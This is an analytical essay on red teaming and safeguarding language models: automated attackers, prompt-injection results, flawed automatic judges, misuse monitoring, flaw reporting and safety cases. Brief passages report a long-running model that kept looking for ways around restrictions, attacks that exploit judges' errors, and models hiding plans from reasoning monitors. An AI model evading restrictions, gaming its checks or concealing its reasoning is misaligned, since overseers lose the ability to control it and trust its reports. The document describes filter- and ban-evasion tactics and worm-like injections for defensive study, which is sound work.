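After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI calls an injection "direct" when the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when it is hidden in other material.

The 0.05% figure suggests that the training worked, but it is a poor measure of how the model would do against other attackers. A model trained against one attacker may have learned to recognise that attacker's usual methods. Wallace and colleagues describe the same problem with earlier training data, which left models good at resisting familiar attacks but vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

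Results from attacks kept out of training are more informative. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. In these tests, the model's resistance rose above 50% and reached 89% at best, so at least one attack in ten still appeared to succeed. Grading errors account for some of these failures, and indirect injections may be harder to resist than direct ones. Even so, the 0.05% figure alone would give readers a much too favourable impression of the model.

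In another test, GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, and fewer than 4% succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a 3.8% success rate for "stronger" injections and notes that the risk adds up over hundreds of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. Real attackers should find it somewhat harder, because the test left out the product's other safeguards.

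GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition except one, which the researchers attributed to a grading mistake. This is the only one of these indirect injection results in which the attacks did not come from GPT-Red. But the contestants wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. A more demanding test would use an attacker that had no part in the training and could revise its attacks against the new model, such as another company's program or a team of experts given a week. The test should also run the same attacker against an older model, because its success rate against the new one would be hard to interpret without a comparison.

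### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacking program can make thousands of attempts and still cover very little if it keeps using the same trick. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how repetitive a small open-weight attacker becomes when it trains against a small open-weight defender and is rewarded only for success. After each round of its training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated how far apart the eight were in a neural network's representation of the text.

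After 24 rounds, the attacks in three separate runs had kept only 61–63% of their original spread, while the attacker's first-try success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the red team getting much better without noticing that its coverage was shrinking.

In two runs the attacks at first became more varied, and no run met Tava's test for reduced diversity until the end. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the experiment used one pair of small models and Tava decided to stop training after seeing that the results had fallen below the threshold. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines six possible causes of the drop in diversity, including the judge's scoring and the diversity measure itself.

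Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale. In early experiments with a single defender, their attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. When an early version faced nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others, which suggests that it was adapting to each. The researchers also describe the finished model's attacks as highly varied, but they judged this by reading the attacks, so readers can't compare the result with Tava's measurements.

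### Goals that somebody has to set

More attempts help most when people can define success exactly. In a prompt injection test, a program can often check whether the agent sent a file or deleted a directory, and the attacker can learn from thousands of such results. If nobody has specified a kind of harm, the attacker has no score to improve. Testers cannot list every misuse, so they cannot give an automated attacker a goal for each one.

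Much of the earlier research did not state the attacker's goals explicitly. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers in most earlier work learned to produce whatever a general safety classifier flagged. Such an attacker might produce only profanity, even if the classifier could also detect more serious harms.

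The NVIDIA researchers instead described each goal in words. A model then wrote specific examples of the goal and instructions for scoring attempts at it, which the researchers used to help train a small attacking model. The trained attacker also did better than the untrained version on goals it had never seen, such as those involving security flaws that safety classifiers rarely cover. People can therefore give the attacker a new goal without retraining it, though they still have to think of the goal.

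One report suggests that an automated attacker can sometimes find methods of attack that a human team could easily overlook. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm in simulations, as agents copied them into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools. However, OpenAI had built GPT-Red to find prompt injections, so these attacks were still of the kind it was designed to look for.

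The scam emails and propaganda that Ovadya obtained in 2023 pose a different problem because he asked for them openly, with no agent to hijack and no hidden instruction to detect. A developer could train an attacker to request propaganda in thousands of ways, but this would need a judge that can tell propaganda from a harmless answer, which automatic judges were particularly bad at in Wan and colleagues' comparison.

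### Judges that reward the wrong answers

Automatic judges often agree well with people on the answers that researchers use to check them, but attacks can produce much stranger answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

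This figure understates how well the judges would do in ordinary use. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right, and left a sample with many difficult cases. It also means the study provides little evidence about harmful answers that the first judge missed.

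The paper's most important finding for automated red teaming is that some attacks succeed mainly by triggering the judge's mistakes. One popular method makes up to 10,000 small variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. With that many tries, even rare mistakes by the judge produce false successes. These may also have inflated Angell and colleagues' figures. The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. A reported success rate of 60% would fall to 30% if people confirmed half of the "harmful" verdicts.

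An attacker that trains on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Tava used one of the four judges in the audit both to reward the attacker and to measure its success, so some of the increase in measured success in that experiment may come from exploiting that judge's errors.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses a panel of three, with another model to settle disagreements, and shows that judges can agree on most answers but only about as often as they would by chance. For example, two judges that each independently marked a random 95% of answers as failures would agree about 90% of the time. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) adds that attackers can manipulate automatic judges, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

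Simple programs are harder to fool than models, but attackers can exploit them as well. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or similar symbols. An attacking model prompted it to reply in Chinese, and the Chinese characters set off the automatic check, so the attack counted as a success although nothing harmful had happened. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacking models commonly use such tricks.

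### The work left for human testers

Human testers are still needed to choose the goals, and they can also supply methods of attack that programs tend to miss. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) gives examples such as building up to a request over several turns or splitting it into parts. These methods work on many models once somebody has found them. However, people often miss the unnatural strings of text that search programs find.

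GPT-Red has had less training on conversations with several turns, on images and on jailbreaks. OpenAI plans to train it further in these areas, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will keep covering attacks through images and longer conversations. Combining attack ideas from people and models seems to help. In tests of *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system with a library of attack methods, the success rate was 75% with methods devised by people, 78% with methods proposed by a model, and at least 82% with both.

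The gain is modest, but it suggests a sensible way to divide the work. An expert could describe a new kind of harm and two or three ways to provoke it, and the program could then try thousands of variations. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red readily follows examples and general guidance about strategy, which makes it suited to this.

People should then read a sample of the results, including attacks that the judge scored as failures. If the judge doesn't recognise a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for producing it and will gradually stop doing so. The final report could contain no examples of that harm even if the attacker had produced it many times early in training.

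## Monitoring, reporting and outside defences after release

Red teamers have to guess what strangers will want from a model, and an automated attacker pursues only the goals that people set for it. After release, the developer can see what people actually ask for. It can then block an answer, close an account or withdraw an update, and outsiders can report harms that the company has missed. These methods draw on information that a red team does not have:

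| Method | Information a red team lacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | Real requests, including kinds that nobody tested | They usually judge one exchange at a time |
| Monitoring of accounts | How one user's requests fit together over weeks | Users can spread their work over many accounts |
| Investigations and bans | Links to websites, posts and victims elsewhere | They take time, and banned users return |
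| Staged or identity-checked access | Who the user is and why they need the model | Criminals steal and resell accounts |
| Rewards for reported flaws | The ideas of people the company never hired | Someone must decide which findings count |
| Public incident reports | Harms that victims and other companies notice | Reports may not reach everyone who needs them |
| Withdrawal of an update | Users' experience of the new version | Users have already met the fault |

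A filter, or classifier, is a program that scores a prompt or an answer for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes filters that check users' requests and evaluate Claude's answers before or after delivery. A check before delivery can stop a harmful answer, whereas a later check can only alert somebody. The later check can be slower and more thorough, though, because the user isn't waiting for it.

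### A hundred false alarms for every scam

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of these draft scams. A filter catches 95% of the scam conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of its flags that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of all conversations that draft scams (here 1 in 100,000), s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. The result is 0.94%, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 105,000.

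A second check on the flagged conversations can help a lot. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones:

| Stage | Scam conversations | Innocent conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the filter | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.94% |
| Kept by the second check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

If a person needed three minutes to review each flag, review would take about 5,000 hours with the filter alone and 93 hours with the second check added. But the second check also raises the number of missed scam conversations from 50 to 145.

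The improvement to 46% depends on the two checks making independent errors. The first filter might flag a bank's genuine fraud warning because it mentions passwords and urgent payments, and a second filter trained on similar examples might flag it for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct.

A company can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary use, where nearly every flag is false. A red team can't, because most of its prompts are attacks. The share of scams caught is harder to measure because the company doesn't know about the scams it missed. Staff could plant scam conversations and count how many are flagged, but real scammers may disguise their requests better.

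### How real filters have fared

The misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are mainly case studies. They describe what some users did when a filter blocked them, but they don't contain enough data to apply the formula to a real filter.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a researcher was planning experiments on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous to people. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's own assessment, these models gave limited help, much of it clerical. If so, the filters reduced the risk without stopping the user.

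Another case shows why a high blocking rate may not deter a persistent attacker. An AI lab wanted to copy Claude's written reasoning to train its own model. It sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority. The lab then launched a larger attack using the few techniques that had worked. It had in effect red-teamed the defences, and its average success rate mattered much less than finding a method it could reuse.

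### Patterns across an account

Many requests from criminals look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. One scam network, probably in Cambodia, invited people to messaging groups where half a dozen supposed investors discussed trading. The scammers had invented the conversation and used the model to translate it from Chinese in a single block. A filter that examined only this translation request would have classified it as normal.

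An even larger example is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas, powered by Claude, that had talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. But the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. A red team could have tested this kind of conversation and reasonably found nothing wrong.

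Users also deliberately split harmful projects into innocent requests. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues had only constructed examples of this. Anthropic has since described a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the project's full purpose. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success.

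Looking at whole accounts can reveal such projects and greatly reduce false alarms. In the scam example, suppose that the 1,000 scam conversations come from 20 accounts with 50 each, and that every innocent user also has 50. The company investigates only accounts with at least five flagged conversations. A scammer's account would have about 47 flagged conversations, while an innocent account would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of reaching five. Among two million accounts, the company would expect to catch all 20 scammers and investigate almost no innocent users.

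Real results would be worse because some legitimate users would trigger false alarms repeatedly. A security officer who writes sample scam emails every week would soon have five flags. Scammers can also use a new account for each conversation and never reach the threshold. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 300 fabricated news stories for social media. However, his program always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A repeated pattern like this can connect accounts that look unrelated, and Anthropic lists the format among the signs that other companies can use to recognise the operation.

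### Investigations and bans

Investigators can also use evidence from outside the chatbot. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to rewrite articles for them. In one sign of coordination, the sites published almost identical stories about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Another investigation, into Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from an outside research group. OpenAI learned something about the Cambodian investment scam when the scammers happened to text one of its investigators.

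Criminals also reveal themselves through routine office tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose workers asked ChatGPT to analyse their accounts and write daily reports on how much money to take from each victim. A few asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A red team that tested only requests for romantic messages would miss these requests.

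OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation on 8 October 2026. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught.

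Monitoring can also reveal what happens after a model refuses. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. A red team would have correctly recorded the refusal as a success for the model but would not have learned that the refusal failed to prevent the harm.

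These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse occur, but poor evidence of how common they are. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks by October 2025, and Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Neither number shows what share of abusers the company caught. Anthropic chose those 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, and it describes the cases in its September 2026 report as unusually notable, not typical. In an earlier report, Anthropic suggested that its cases probably reflect patterns across all leading models, which is plausible, but cases from one company aren't enough to establish it.

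Much of the evidence about impact also comes from the criminals' own claims. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had asked for help identifying events they could falsely take credit for. The companies sometimes have an interest in the subject as well. One of the campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* spread the claim that AI data centres raise families' electricity bills, which is inconvenient for an AI company. The accounts behind the campaign may well have been deceptive, but outsiders need enough evidence to check that.

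Banning accounts rarely ends an operation permanently. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, when OpenAI banned accounts connected to scams in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations. OpenAI and Anthropic both share what they find with other companies, which makes it harder for a banned user to continue elsewhere. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed to one of OpenAI's earlier cases.

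### Harm before detection

Monitoring can usually reveal misuse of a model only after it has begun. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that an Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to news outlets under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The romance scam in OpenAI's February 2026 report was probably defrauding hundreds of people each month before the company banned it.

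Anthropic argues that it may catch an influence operation while someone is still planning it, before social media companies have anything to detect. Most of the content it found had drawn little or no genuine attention. But Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail to find an audience, so its intervention may not explain the lack of attention. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network early, although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

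The delay matters less for harms that accumulate. If a company shuts down a scam in its second month, it can still protect the people the scammers would have cheated in the third. It can also use what it learned to write new filters and red-teaming prompts. But with a harm such as an engineered epidemic, the first success could be a catastrophe, so developers need safeguards that act before the user gets the answer, including limits on who can use the model.

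### Deciding who may use a model

Developers can release a model in stages, starting with a small group whose use they can watch closely. OpenAI did this with its long-running model and noticed that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions. Red teaming can show that a model will answer a question about toxins, but not whether a future user who asks it will intend harm. Developers can therefore also limit the riskiest abilities to people who prove their identity and purpose.

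Anthropic draws its argument for such checks from biology. Two researchers used Claude in work on venoms and toxins, which could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The filter let most of this work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The company concludes that no filter can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that only programmes for trusted users can offer advanced biological abilities safely. The argument is strong for expert dual-use requests but weaker for everyday tasks such as writing emails, where identity checks would burden millions of people to catch a few malicious users.

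Identity checks can also fail because someone other than the verified customer may be using the account. Anthropic found one account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In another case, attackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. Investigators who looked only at the account holder's identity would have blamed the company. Developers therefore need to watch for sudden changes in how a trusted customer behaves, as banks do with payment cards.

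### Reports from people outside the company

Users and independent researchers notice faults that never trigger a filter. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 specialists in fields including law, security and machine learning. The specialists call for protections for outside researchers, standard reports and a way to coordinate responses. Coordination matters because companies often build on the same models. A flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

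*FLARE-AI*, a paper on flaw reporting, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and identified five recurring difficulties:

- People can't easily find where to send a report.
- It is unclear which problems each system covers.
- The forms don't collect the right information.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who need them.
- Reporters lack guidance on strict-liability cases, where a person may break the law by possessing certain material even if they only want to report it.

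The paper accompanies a free reporting system of the same name. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that anyone can use it to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system, and that it is meant to send one report to everyone concerned. If a customer found that a travel company's chatbot could be tricked into revealing bookings, the travel company, the developer of the underlying model and other companies that use the model could all receive the same report.

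When the system launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports, so there was not yet evidence that it could speed up repairs. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Myers describes a related plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center and quotes Longpre's warning that the proposal "can't just be a framework on paper". Useful measures of progress would be the share of reports that lead to a fix and how long each fix takes.

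Companies can also pay outsiders to report flaws. Rewards attract people the company would not have hired, who can keep testing after release. The company must state what it will pay for. One option is the rule used at the 2024 DEF CON competition, where contestants had to show that the system failed more often than its documentation claimed. Rewards can also attract criminals. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He appeared to study other people's flaw reports to prepare his attacks, so companies need to protect reports of flaws they have not yet fixed.

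When a report shows that an update caused the fault, the quickest remedy may be to withdraw the update, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This works only if an earlier version lacks the fault, so it would not help if every version will write a scam message about a missing parcel.

### The cost to privacy

All account monitoring requires a company to examine what people write, which is often private. In the scam example, nearly all the conversations the first filter flags are innocent, and some would be about illness, debt or an unhappy marriage. The second check therefore helps protect privacy as well as improve efficiency.

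The misuse reports show how much a company can learn about its users from their conversations. Anthropic could identify several users' employers and roles, and it followed one weapons project through to its failed test. It argues that providers now have information about threats that even governments lack, and that they could share it with the authorities in extreme cases. Sharing it could prevent serious crimes, but lawyers, journalists and dissidents may discuss equally sensitive things with a model, and a government could demand those conversations too.

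Anthropic wants developers to retain enough data to identify misuse, at least for advanced biology. This is reasonable for a small set of dangerous abilities, particularly if users know about it in advance. Keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely in case some turn out to be scams would be harder to justify. A company can limit the intrusion by having programs do the first review, deleting unflagged conversations quickly, recording each time an employee opens one and letting users appeal against bans. However, investigators can't look back through deleted conversations.

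### Models that nobody monitors

This monitoring doesn't cover models that people download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't read the conversations or ban the user. Some of the operations that developers have found already used such models. The Chinese law enforcement campaigns described in OpenAI's February 2026 report used locally run models along with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic found a military researcher in China who used Claude along with a model running on an internal network.

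Closing an account may therefore move the misuse where no developer can observe it. Closing it can still be worthwhile if the model the user switches to is weaker or takes more effort to run. Users who combine several models may also leave traces with one company while hiding most of their work from it. But as freely available models improve, developers' monitoring will miss more misuse.

A criminal who uses a language model still has to reach victims, usually through a service that somebody else runs. In OpenAI's cases, the posts with large audiences got them mainly because popular accounts had published them, and the romance scammers relied on targeted advertising. WhatsApp banned the Cambodian network's investment groups, which disrupted the scam without any change to a language model. Social networks, advertisers, phone companies and banks can take such action whichever model wrote the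 text.

### Violet teaming

Ovadya's proposal for violet teaming starts from a similar concern. He told Marketplace in 2023 that economic incentives worked against slowing AI development, so society needed to become more resilient quickly. He contrasted violet teaming with blue teaming, which defends only the system itself. He wanted developers to find ways to use the technology to protect people, and to give those building such defences access as early as possible, ideally before the public. One example was a tool that detects fraud or manipulation in large amounts of text.

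He also thought that companies should not set the limits alone. He suggested asking a representative sample of the people affected, as Meta had already done in small citizens' assemblies on climate misinformation. Such a group could help decide whether a chatbot should write sample scam emails for staff training.

The most widely used defence of the kind Ovadya described may be ChatGPT. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used it to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. The company had also seen ChatGPT help people recognise the scam in every scam operation the report covered. The ratio is encouraging, but it does not show that the benefits outweigh the harm. One scammer can send the same message to thousands of people, while each person who checks a message protects only themselves or a few others. OpenAI also can't count the scam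 conversations it has failed to recognise.

Later writers have used the term more broadly. Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, count a US military research programme on making models harder to deceive as an early example, and mention models designed to resist retraining for harmful purposes. Both mainly protect the model, so by Ovadya's distinction they are closer to blue teaming. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024) gives the example of AI models that screen the biological sequences they generate and stop harmful ones from reaching the user, which fits his idea better.

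Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, describe what they believe was the first exercise to put violet teaming into practice. They brought together experts in biology, AI, security and government to discuss a hypothetical AI system for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of samples for viruses and other organisms that could cause disease. Groups of four or five had about an hour for each of three sessions:

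1. As advisers to the US Department of Defense, they proposed the most useful abilities for the system.
2. As a well-funded group planning a biological attack, they looked for ways to exploit those abilities.
3. As government officials, they planned how to introduce the system and deal with the risks they had found.

In the second session, the groups unexpectedly found that using AI to design more dangerous pathogens, often the focus of policy discussions at the time, would make an attacker's work slower and more complicated. Tampering with the data or breaking into the system seemed more realistic. An attacker could then create a flood of false positives to hide a real attack or destroy confidence in the warnings. In the third session, the group changed one promising plan after experts on government pointed out that it required legal powers the agency did not have.

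One group also considered an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Technical security can make this less likely but cannot rule it out. The group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. This defence would work even if the intruder had used a downloaded model that no company could monitor.

The workshop shows that such an exercise is feasible and can produce practical ideas, but it is weak evidence that violet teaming works better than other methods, because the organisers assessed their own event and had no comparison group. The participants also discussed an imaginary system and did not try the central part of Ovadya's proposal, which was to use a model to build a defence. A stronger test would put one of their ideas into practice. For example, an agency could plant false laboratory results during a drill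 and count how many officials phoned the laboratory before acting on them.

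## Independent audits and safety cases

A company that has red-teamed a chatbot, replayed old conversations through it, tested its filters and planned its monitoring still has to decide whether to release it. It can't simply add the results together, because a jailbreak, a forecast rate and a false-alarm rate are different kinds of evidence. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can write the case.

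### A small safety case for email fraud

Suppose that a company wants to show that its new chatbot will not materially increase email fraud. Its safety case needs four parts:

- Claim: in its first year, the chatbot with all its safeguards will raise the number of people cheated by email by no more than 1%.
- Argument: few fraudsters will get past the safeguards, and those who do will cheat only slightly more people than they would have with other tools.
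- Evidence: red-team results, replayed conversations, filter tests and monitoring records.
- Stated doubts: the ways in which the case could be wrong, such as fraudsters whom the company has never detected.

If fraudsters already cheat 100,000 people a year by email, the claim allows 1,000 more. The company can estimate the number of extra victims as

F × b × u,

where F is the number of fraudsters who try to use the chatbot, b is the share of them who get past the safeguards for long enough to run a scam, and u is the average number of extra people each of these cheats because of the chatbot. Take some invented figures. If 2,000 fraudsters try, 10% get through and each cheats three extra people, the total is 600 and the claim holds. Doubling any one of these figures would raise the total to 1,200 and defeat it.

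### What each kind of evidence contributes

The company could estimate F from monitoring of its previous model. If it banned 2,000 accounts for fraud last year, 2,000 is a reasonable starting point. But the true number of fraudsters is higher if many escaped detection, and lower if some had several accounts each.

Red teaming is the best way to estimate b. The company could give ten testers ordinary accounts on the finished product and two days each to produce a usable scam. If one of the ten succeeds, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. The safety case requires b to be at most 16.7%, so this test is far too small. Even with 100 testers and ten successes, the interval would be 4.9% to 17.6%, which still extends slightly above the limit. Testers may also give up sooner than people who make a living from fraud.

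Testing a filter with planted scam conversations helps show how often it would catch fraudsters, who may then lose their accounts. But real scammers may be harder to catch than the tests suggest.

Replaying past conversations shows how often the new model would write scam messages in response to the same requests. A sharp rise over the old model would suggest that b is too low. But a replay can't show what a fraudster would try after a refusal.

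None of these methods measures u. To measure it, the company would need an experiment in which some people write scam emails with the chatbot, others write them with the best alternative, and consenting volunteers receive both kinds. Heiding and Lermen's trial with older volunteers did not make this comparison. The company might be tempted to guess u instead, although u affects the result as much as the other two figures do.

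After release, monitoring can show whether the safety case still holds. The company should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the claim, such as twice as many fraud bans in a month as expected. This protects later victims but not the earliest ones.

The table sets the main methods against four questions a company may have about any fault.

| Method | Does a fault exist? | How common is it? | Does the fix hold? | Is it happening now? |
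|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by people | Yes, if the testers find it | No | Against testers of similar skill | No |
| Automated red teaming | Yes, if a judge can recognise it | Only among the attacker's own prompts | Against new attacks from an independent attacker | No |
| Benchmarks | Only for harms on the list | Only among the benchmark's prompts | Mainly for old faults | No |
| Deployment simulation | Yes, if it is fairly common | Yes, for ordinary use | For ordinary users, not attackers | No |
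| Filter tests with planted cases | Only for faults in the filter | Only among the planted cases | For similar disguises | No |
| Monitoring and reports | Yes, but often after harm has begun | Only for the cases detected | Yes, if users try again | Yes |
| Outside audits | Auditors can run their own tests | Auditors can check the company's figures | Auditors can repeat the tests | Only with access to current records |

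### Three arguments for release

A company could defend the fraud claim by arguing that the model is not capable of helping, that the safeguards work, or that the remaining harm is small compared with what other tools already allow.

A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, in which case u would be zero and the safeguards would hardly matter. One reproducible success refutes this argument. Repeated failures support it only if the testers tried hard, preferably with a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses may still have the ability. The argument has already failed for scam emails, since some of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers clicked on links in messages that chatbots wrote. It may still work for harms that require rare expertise, but it weakens as models improve.

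The argument that the safeguards hold depends on how often fraudsters get past them. A bypass that fraudsters can easily reuse would refute it. If an expert needs a month to find a bypass, that does not immediately refute the argument, since few fraudsters would go to that trouble. But if the expert posts the method online, fraudsters could start getting through more often within hours. The safety case therefore needs to cover how quickly the company can repair a safeguard as well as how often the safeguard works.

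The argument from other tools compares the chatbot with what fraudsters already have, including models they can download. An experiment showing that people cheat many more victims with this chatbot than with the alternatives would refute it. The argument is sensible for one product, but it can justify a lot of harm when every company relies on it. If five companies each added 600 victims, the total would be 3,000, or 3%, though each company's safety case would pass. A company can also compare each new model with its last one and stay within the limit each time while fraud grows every year. Regulators could prevent this by setting a fixed baseline, such as the level of fraud in a particular year.

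### Checks that fail together

Several pieces of evidence make a strong case only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose that a red team, a replay and a filter each miss 10% of scam types. If they miss them independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. Now suppose that all three use the same model to judge messages, and that this model never recognises 5% of scam types. If c is the share that every check misses and m is each check's independent miss rate for the rest, the share that gets past all three is

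c + (1 − c)m³,

which is 5.1%, about 50 times as high. A fourth check using the same judge would reduce it only to 5.0%. Paying people to read a sample of the messages would probably do more good, because they are likely to make different mistakes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. The company acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. It also explains that monitoring depends on how much of a model's intentions show up in its reasoning and actions. If a new model wrote down less of its plans, every monitor that reads its reasoning would become less effective at once.

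### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer, which it presented as a step towards safety cases. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. They do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, so they could not support the claim about email fraud.

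The three main parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make the model act as its developers intend, for example by penalising attempts to exploit a test. Containment is meant to keep the model inside its testing environment, and OpenAI recommends repeatedly using models from the same training run to attack that environment. Monitoring should detect misbehaviour, alert staff and pause the run before harm occurs. OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, setting limits on this that can block further progress, and storing records of the models' actions where nobody can alter them.

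OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In its November post, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would be far better than existing practice. OpenAI moved from a proposal to a procedure in less than two months, but judging the quality of the safety cases requires reading the finished documents.

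### What outside auditors add

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using information the public can't see. In the fraud case, an auditor could examine the raw red-team transcripts, ask how the company arrived at u, and find out whether it omitted a less favourable test.

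Auditors need access, independence and the right to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues think access should extend to the inner workings of models, training records and interviews with staff. Independence matters because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. If auditors can't publish, the company can release the good findings and keep the bad ones private.

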